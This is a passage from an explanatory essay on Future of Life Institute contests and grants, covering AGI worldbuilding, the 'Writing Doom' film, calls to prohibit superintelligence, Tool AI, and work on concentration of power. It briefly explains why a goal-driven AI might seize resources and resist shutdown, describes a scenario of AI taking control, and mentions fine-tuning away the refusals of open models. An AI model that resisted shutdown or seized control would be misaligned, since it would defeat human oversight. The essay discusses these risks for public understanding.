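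The winning worlds differ on what matters most. Theodore, a commenter on Yass's appendix, objected that a dream of eternal life had won while the world needed economic and democratic reform. Yass replied that showing such reforms as an especially important part of history would not have been honest. In "Peace Through Prophecy", such reforms save the world. "Core Central" and "Digital Nations" also conflict. If two AGIs with slightly different values are dangerous, a world with many digital persons, some of whom found their own nations, is safe only as long as every one of them stays within its limits.

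None of the three worlds explains how to give the first AGI the right goals. "To Light" leaves the problem to the alliance, and "Core Central" relies on an analysis that nobody can yet perform. "Peace Through Prophecy" most openly presents the problem as unsolved, with its researchers still testing several methods against one another in 2045. As roadmaps, the worlds are more useful for showing how countries might come to cooperate than what they should then build.

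### What has happened since

In November 2022, seven months after entries closed, the Pacific state of Tuvalu announced that it would recreate itself online as the sea rose. The Future of Life Institute presented this as the world imagined in "Digital Nations" coming true and said that Tuvalu had been the first state to "go virtual". That was premature, because Tuvalu had only announced a plan and its people still lived on the islands. In 2023 Tuvalu did amend its constitution to declare that the state will continue even if it loses its land, which is close to the entry's central idea, though nothing suggests that the entry influenced the amendment.

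In the same entry, progress in deep learning stalls and AGI comes from designs closer to the brain, but large language models have kept improving quickly through 2026. Wagner's opening step looks more accurate. Many Chinese local governments adopted DeepSeek's models for office work in early 2025, about a year later than in his story, although automating paperwork is much less ambitious than competing to invent new institutions. In his world, places such as Próspera, a semi-independent city in Honduras, also flourish with their own laws, but the Honduran Supreme Court ruled the legal basis for such zones unconstitutional in 2024.

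Talking with animals has become a serious research goal. At an OpenAI event in January 2026, a speaker described how AI had helped to find vowel-like structures in the calls of sperm whales, though finding such structures is still far from knowing what the calls mean. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Animals are Talking to Each Other. Can AI Help Us Understand Them?* (2026), Aza Raskin of the Earth Species Project imagines birds that vote and dolphins that represent themselves in court. Both ideas would fit well into "AI for the People".

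The Future of Life Institute hoped the worlds would inspire real initiatives, but no policy, film or new organisation appears to have come from any of them. Yass wanted to make a radio play and thought about a film, but ran out of time and submitted a drawing. Mani, who studies how to communicate catastrophic risks, told Riesen that recommendations from scenario exercises often never reach policy.

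The contest's clearest effects were on the authors. Before he entered, Yass had seen no answer to the geopolitical problems AI raises, and he now has one he thinks might work. Mani says the contest was one of the first times some of her colleagues had tried to think hopefully about the future, and that they found it difficult.

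## The superintelligence contests and the grants

In 2022, FLI asked worldbuilders to explain how a world with AGI could turn out well. In 2024, it ran a creative contest called Superintelligence Imagined, which was open from 31 May to 31 August. Entrants had to answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" in any medium that people could view online.

In its brief for *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), the Future of Life Institute bluntly states its view that if people create agents more capable than humans in every way, they should expect to lose control by default. It still put counter-arguments on the reading list, since entrants might have to persuade a sceptical audience.

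Judges scored the entries on three criteria, none of which required a work to propose a solution. FLI gave the most weight to how well a work conveyed the risks to its intended audience, and warned that an entry weak on this was very unlikely to win. The second criterion was scientific accuracy and plausibility, because an unrealistic danger would not persuade anyone to take the issue seriously. The third was accessibility and portability, or how easily a work could reach many people in many settings.

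FLI received more than 180 submissions. The nine judges FLI named included its own communications director, a head of compliance at Google, and Beatrice Erkers, who runs Foresight's Existential Hope program. Erkers praised one runner-up because it was not "all doomy". FLI had planned five prizes of $10,000, but it liked one film so much that it added a grand prize of $20,000, raising the total to $70,000.

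### "Writing Doom" and the other winners

The film was "Writing Doom" by the British filmmaker Suzy Shepherd. It is set in the writers' room of a television show, where the team has to make an artificial superintelligence the villain of the next season, with help from a newcomer who has a background in machine learning. Writers need to know what a villain wants and how it could get it, so Shepherd can present the theory of AI risk as a series of plot problems.

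One of Shepherd's examples is a chess version of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. The reasoning behind such examples is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more computers and energy, and impossible to achieve after somebody switches the system off. An AI with a harmless goal could therefore have reasons to seize resources and resist control, even if it didn't hate people.

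Shepherd's characters disagree, so doubtful viewers can hear someone argue their side. But she also wrote the answers, and her sceptics can only raise objections she thought of. The chess example also assumes a machine that pursues one goal without limit. It is much harder to judge whether systems trained largely on human language would behave like that than whether such a machine would be dangerous.

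The film runs for 27 minutes and has had at least 507,000 views on YouTube, far more than any count available for the podcast on the 2022 worlds. If the average viewer watched a third of it, which is a guess, people spent about 4.6 million minutes watching it, or 228 minutes for each dollar of the grand prize. This ratio overstates the contest's cost-effectiveness because it leaves out Shepherd's own time and costs. View counts also don't measure how many people changed their minds.

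The five other winners received $10,000 each:

- Effct, a six-member team, designed magazine covers from a future in which superintelligence has gone wrong.
- Dr Waku, a Canadian YouTuber, interviewed the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.
- Zeaus Koh and Nainika Gupta made an explainer for young people, partly with LEGO animation.
- Karl von Wendt told the story of a president's "Great Plan", which needs many new data centres and which nobody may question.
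- Marcus Eriksen, Vanessa Morrow and Alberto Hidalgo created "ZARA MARS", a graphic novel with a discussion guide for classrooms.

Dr Waku wrote that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the contest. This is a rare direct claim that the prize led to something new. Seven runners-up received no money. One was "Ctrl+Cmd", a video game in which players run an AI company. The judge Justin Liang complained that nearly every technological advance in the game seemed to make society worse off.

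### From a contest to a call for prohibition

FLI treats Superintelligence Imagined as communications work, listing it on its *Communications* page but not on the Futures Program's page. The division is not strict, because the communications team also lists the 2022 worldbuilding contest among its projects.

The 2024 contest had let artists find their own argument about superintelligence, but the same team's next contest asked them to promote Aguirre's. In 2025 he published *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that urges governments to close the "gates" to AI that is simultaneously autonomous, general and smarter than people. FLI then offered prizes for work that would spread the essay's ideas. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* page, entries were due in November 2025 and had to take no more than 20 minutes to enjoy. Aguirre and his colleagues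 judged them, partly on the entrants' plans for reaching an audience. FLI also promised a $30 voucher to anyone who recruited another entrant.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received more than 300 submissions and gave out over $100,000, according to its newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). Three of the five grand prizes went to games. In "The AI After Tomorrow", a board game by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, two players cooperate to find four ways of containing AGI before six disasters occur. Radina Kraeva's "The Alignment Game" puts the player in charge of AI policy for seven decisions, which lead to one of six endings. In Nick Shapiro's game, the player runs an AI start-up under growing pressure. The other two winners were an animation about the race to AGI and "The Button", Vaibhav Jain's story about a safety researcher who is terrified that her own laboratory will win that race.

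The brief had also called for positive visions. It suggested a story about someone in 2050 looking back on how humanity came to flourish, and mentioned a possible special prize for the best hopeful future. None of the five top winners seems to be mainly a positive vision. The games come closest to the 2022 exercise, since players must find their own way out of the danger.

On 22 October 2025, between the contest's launch and its deadline, FLI released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the first signatories. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. According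 to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, FLI's polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo.

### Does this contradict the 2022 premise?

The statement is compatible with the worldbuilding contest. The 2022 rules required AGI but not superintelligence, and the prohibition would end once its two conditions were met. One winning world, "Peace Through Prophecy", has a similar policy. Its governments suppress advanced research outside a single international program while they work on safety.

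Aguirre's essay is harder to reconcile with the contest. He would allow general AI at a human level, but not systems that are also fully autonomous and smarter than people. The 2022 rules described an AGI at least as good as a human at every task, which would be at or past the limit he sets.

However, FLI offered AGI as a premise for stories, not as a recommendation, and it never endorsed the worlds people built on it. In 2022 FLI invited the public to imagine living well with AGI, but by 2025 it wanted governments to stop companies from building it. FLI does not seem to have explained this shift directly, but FLI's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, comes close to doing so. Aguirre argues that people can have almost everything they want from AI without AGI, by building what he calls Tool AI.

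A tool, in Aguirre's sense, stays under human control. People make the important decisions, and any part that acts by itself comes with a guarantee, meaning a well-supported estimate of how likely it is to fail. Engineers already provide such estimates in other fields where failure can kill. Aguirre hopes that mathematicians and AI systems will eventually prove that a program has properties such as a working off-switch, though he calls this very ambitious.

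Aguirre argues that humanity would lose little by giving up AGI. Narrow systems already outperform people at particular tasks, and scientists with better tools can do much of what an artificial scientist would do. If some benefit does require AGI, he argues, humanity can wait until it is safe, whereas a catastrophe may be impossible to undo. He admits that cures for some diseases would come later and calls this a real loss.

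The argument for waiting is persuasive if the risk of catastrophe is high, but people who die in the meantime never receive the delayed benefits, and the delay only helps if rival countries accept it too. Aguirre thought tools were probably manageable as long as they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of 2025, but AI has advanced a great deal since then. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, he still argues for tools under human control, backed by legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

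### Cancer and the global goals

Cancer is a good test of this position, because a cure is among the most attractive promises AI companies make. In her March 2026 essay *AI vs Cancer*, Javorsky examines where AI already speeds up research, where the promises fall short, and what researchers, governments and funders should do next. Her father had died of cancer more than a decade earlier, and she began by checking how far treatment had advanced since then.

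Javorsky distinguishes between AI solutions derived from first principles and those derived from data. A program can master chess from the rules alone, but nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body, so medical AI depends on what people have measured. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) argues that AI cannot analyse patient data that nobody collected, and that any treatment is flawed if patients risk bankruptcy to get it.

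This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone will cure cancer. It is weaker against the view that superintelligence would help a great deal, because a very capable system might also design better experiments, cheaper trials or new ways to collect the missing data. Javorsky's case is hardest to answer on the problems such a system could not solve, such as making a hospital share its records or an insurer pay for a drug. In *F Cancer*, the AI critic Gary Marcus agreed with much of the essay, especially its attack on the belief that technology can solve everything. FLI promoted the essay with a contest for memes about its ideas, whereas entrants in 2022 had written 23-year timelines.

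The program had been funding similar ideas for two years. In February 2024 it invited research on AI and the United Nations' goals for poverty, health, energy and climate, and separately asked for designs for global institutions to govern AGI. The calls drew 130 entrants from 39 countries. In July the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced 16 grants of $15,000 each, or $240,000 in all. Javorsky said at the time that society could already have most of AI's benefits if developers built systems for specific problems. The program therefore held a version of the Tool AI position before Aguirre published his essay.

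Ten grants funded work on the UN goals, much of it by researchers in the countries concerned. Nicholas Ngepah in South Africa and Patrick Owoche in Kenya addressed AI's role in reducing maternal deaths. Surekha Tetali in India proposed to study how AI could help people cope with heat. Andrés García-Suaza focused on AI's effect on jobs and poverty in Colombia, where it might set a goal back as well as advance it. A $15,000 grant can pay for a study of such questions, but would hardly cover a clinical trial of a tool for preventing maternal deaths.

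The other six grants funded designs for institutions. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge proposed an international AI agency and a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European states run together, to centralise and monitor the development of AGI, whereas Joshua Tan of Metagov and Oxford proposed a network of publicly funded laboratories. A central project is easier to inspect and leaves fewer rivals to race against, but it gives whoever controls it enormous power. A network spreads that power but gives inspectors more places to watch.

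José Villalobos Ruiz of the Institute for Law & AI worked on a treaty to prohibit misaligned AGI. Such a treaty would need an agreed test for misalignment, which was also missing from the winning worlds of 2022. Katharina Zuegel of the Forum on Information and Democracy proposed "Fair Trade AI", a mechanism to ensure that AGI is ethical and trustworthy. If it works like the Fair Trade label on coffee, it will influence companies that need to please their customers, but not a military laboratory. Justin Bullock and Joel Christoph each designed a global body to oversee AGI projects.

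### Keeping power out of a few hands

Any institution strong enough to control AGI could also abuse that control. The program's largest call for proposals addressed this danger, offering up to $4 million in July 2024 for projects to counter the concentration of power through AI. FLI's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* page describes three ways power could become concentrated. Governments could use AI to watch their citizens and manipulate public debate until democracy collapses. Companies could become monopolies more powerful than elected governments, with whole industries dependent on them. Or AI systems themselves could take control of the economy and politics, leaving no human in charge.

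Javorsky thinks the first two could happen without AGI. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, she points out that companies have always needed workers, which gives workers some power. If AI can do more and more of their tasks, one company could control the labour as well as the capital. This is a plausible danger, though its size depends on how many firms sell comparable AI. Competition between them would leave more of the gains with customers, even if workers still lost out.

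FLI considers open-source AI a useful but insufficient remedy. Many people favor it because anyone can download and adapt a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so small groups rarely build their own. Large companies can also gain from openness. Javorsky's example is Meta, which gave its models away while it earned its money elsewhere. Outside developers improved the models for free, and rivals that wanted to sell theirs had to compete with a free product.

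Aguirre compares AI to operating systems, where Microsoft, Apple and Google dominate despite open alternatives. The history only partly supports him, since free software such as Linux runs much of the internet and saves smaller firms from paying for a rival's system. But it does support FLI's narrower claim that openness alone doesn't break up large companies. FLI also worries about safety, because users can remove the safeguards from an open model. Javorsky would still keep models as open as safety allows, partly because safety researchers need capable models to study.

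These views shaped what FLI was willing to fund. It discouraged proposals that treated "democratization" as just making AI widely available, or that dismissed the growth of AI's abilities or the need for safety. It did not want proposals that repeated old remedies for monopoly without adding anything new for AI, or projects that were not centred on AI. It also ruled out schemes likely to hand power to AI systems, even decentralised ones. It welcomed ideas including publicly controlled AI and the loyal assistants that Aguirre and Dempsey had worked on since 2019.

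FLI made 13 awards. It had expected projects to cost between $100,000 and $500,000 each and to last up to three years. If the awards used the full $4 million, the average was about $308,000.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to use data without handing it over, received one of the awards. AI companies usually copy what they need from news sites, research institutions and other sources, which then have little to bargain with except a lawsuit. OpenMined planned to build a working prototype of a system in which each provider keeps its material on its own machines, decides who may use it, answers an AI system's queries there and collects a payment for each one.

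This would suit information that changes, such as news, because an AI company has a reason to return for updates. It would do less for an old archive that companies have already copied. Large publishers might also collect most of the money, so the scheme could move wealth away from AI companies without spreading it widely.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, used its award to address the conflict between openness and safety. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training, called fine-tuning. The center planned to invite research on safeguards that survive such tampering. If they worked, developers could release powerful models with less fear of misuse, and one of FLI's main objections to open models would weaken. But an attacker with the weights can keep trying in private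 until the money runs out, so a safeguard may only make tampering expensive, which would stop an amateur more easily than a government.

CalMatters, which covers California politics, and The Markup, which covers technology, planned to investigate who controls the development of AI. They also planned to extend Digital Democracy, their tool for following state politics, to track AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying, so that readers could see how the money shapes legislation. A public record of AI lobbying is specific enough to meet FLI's demand for something new, even though investigative reporting is a very old check on power. The record's value will depend on whether the reporters cover every side. FLI also has a stake in AI legislation. Its newsletter called the passage of New York's AI safety law "a huge win", so a complete record of influence would have to include FLI.
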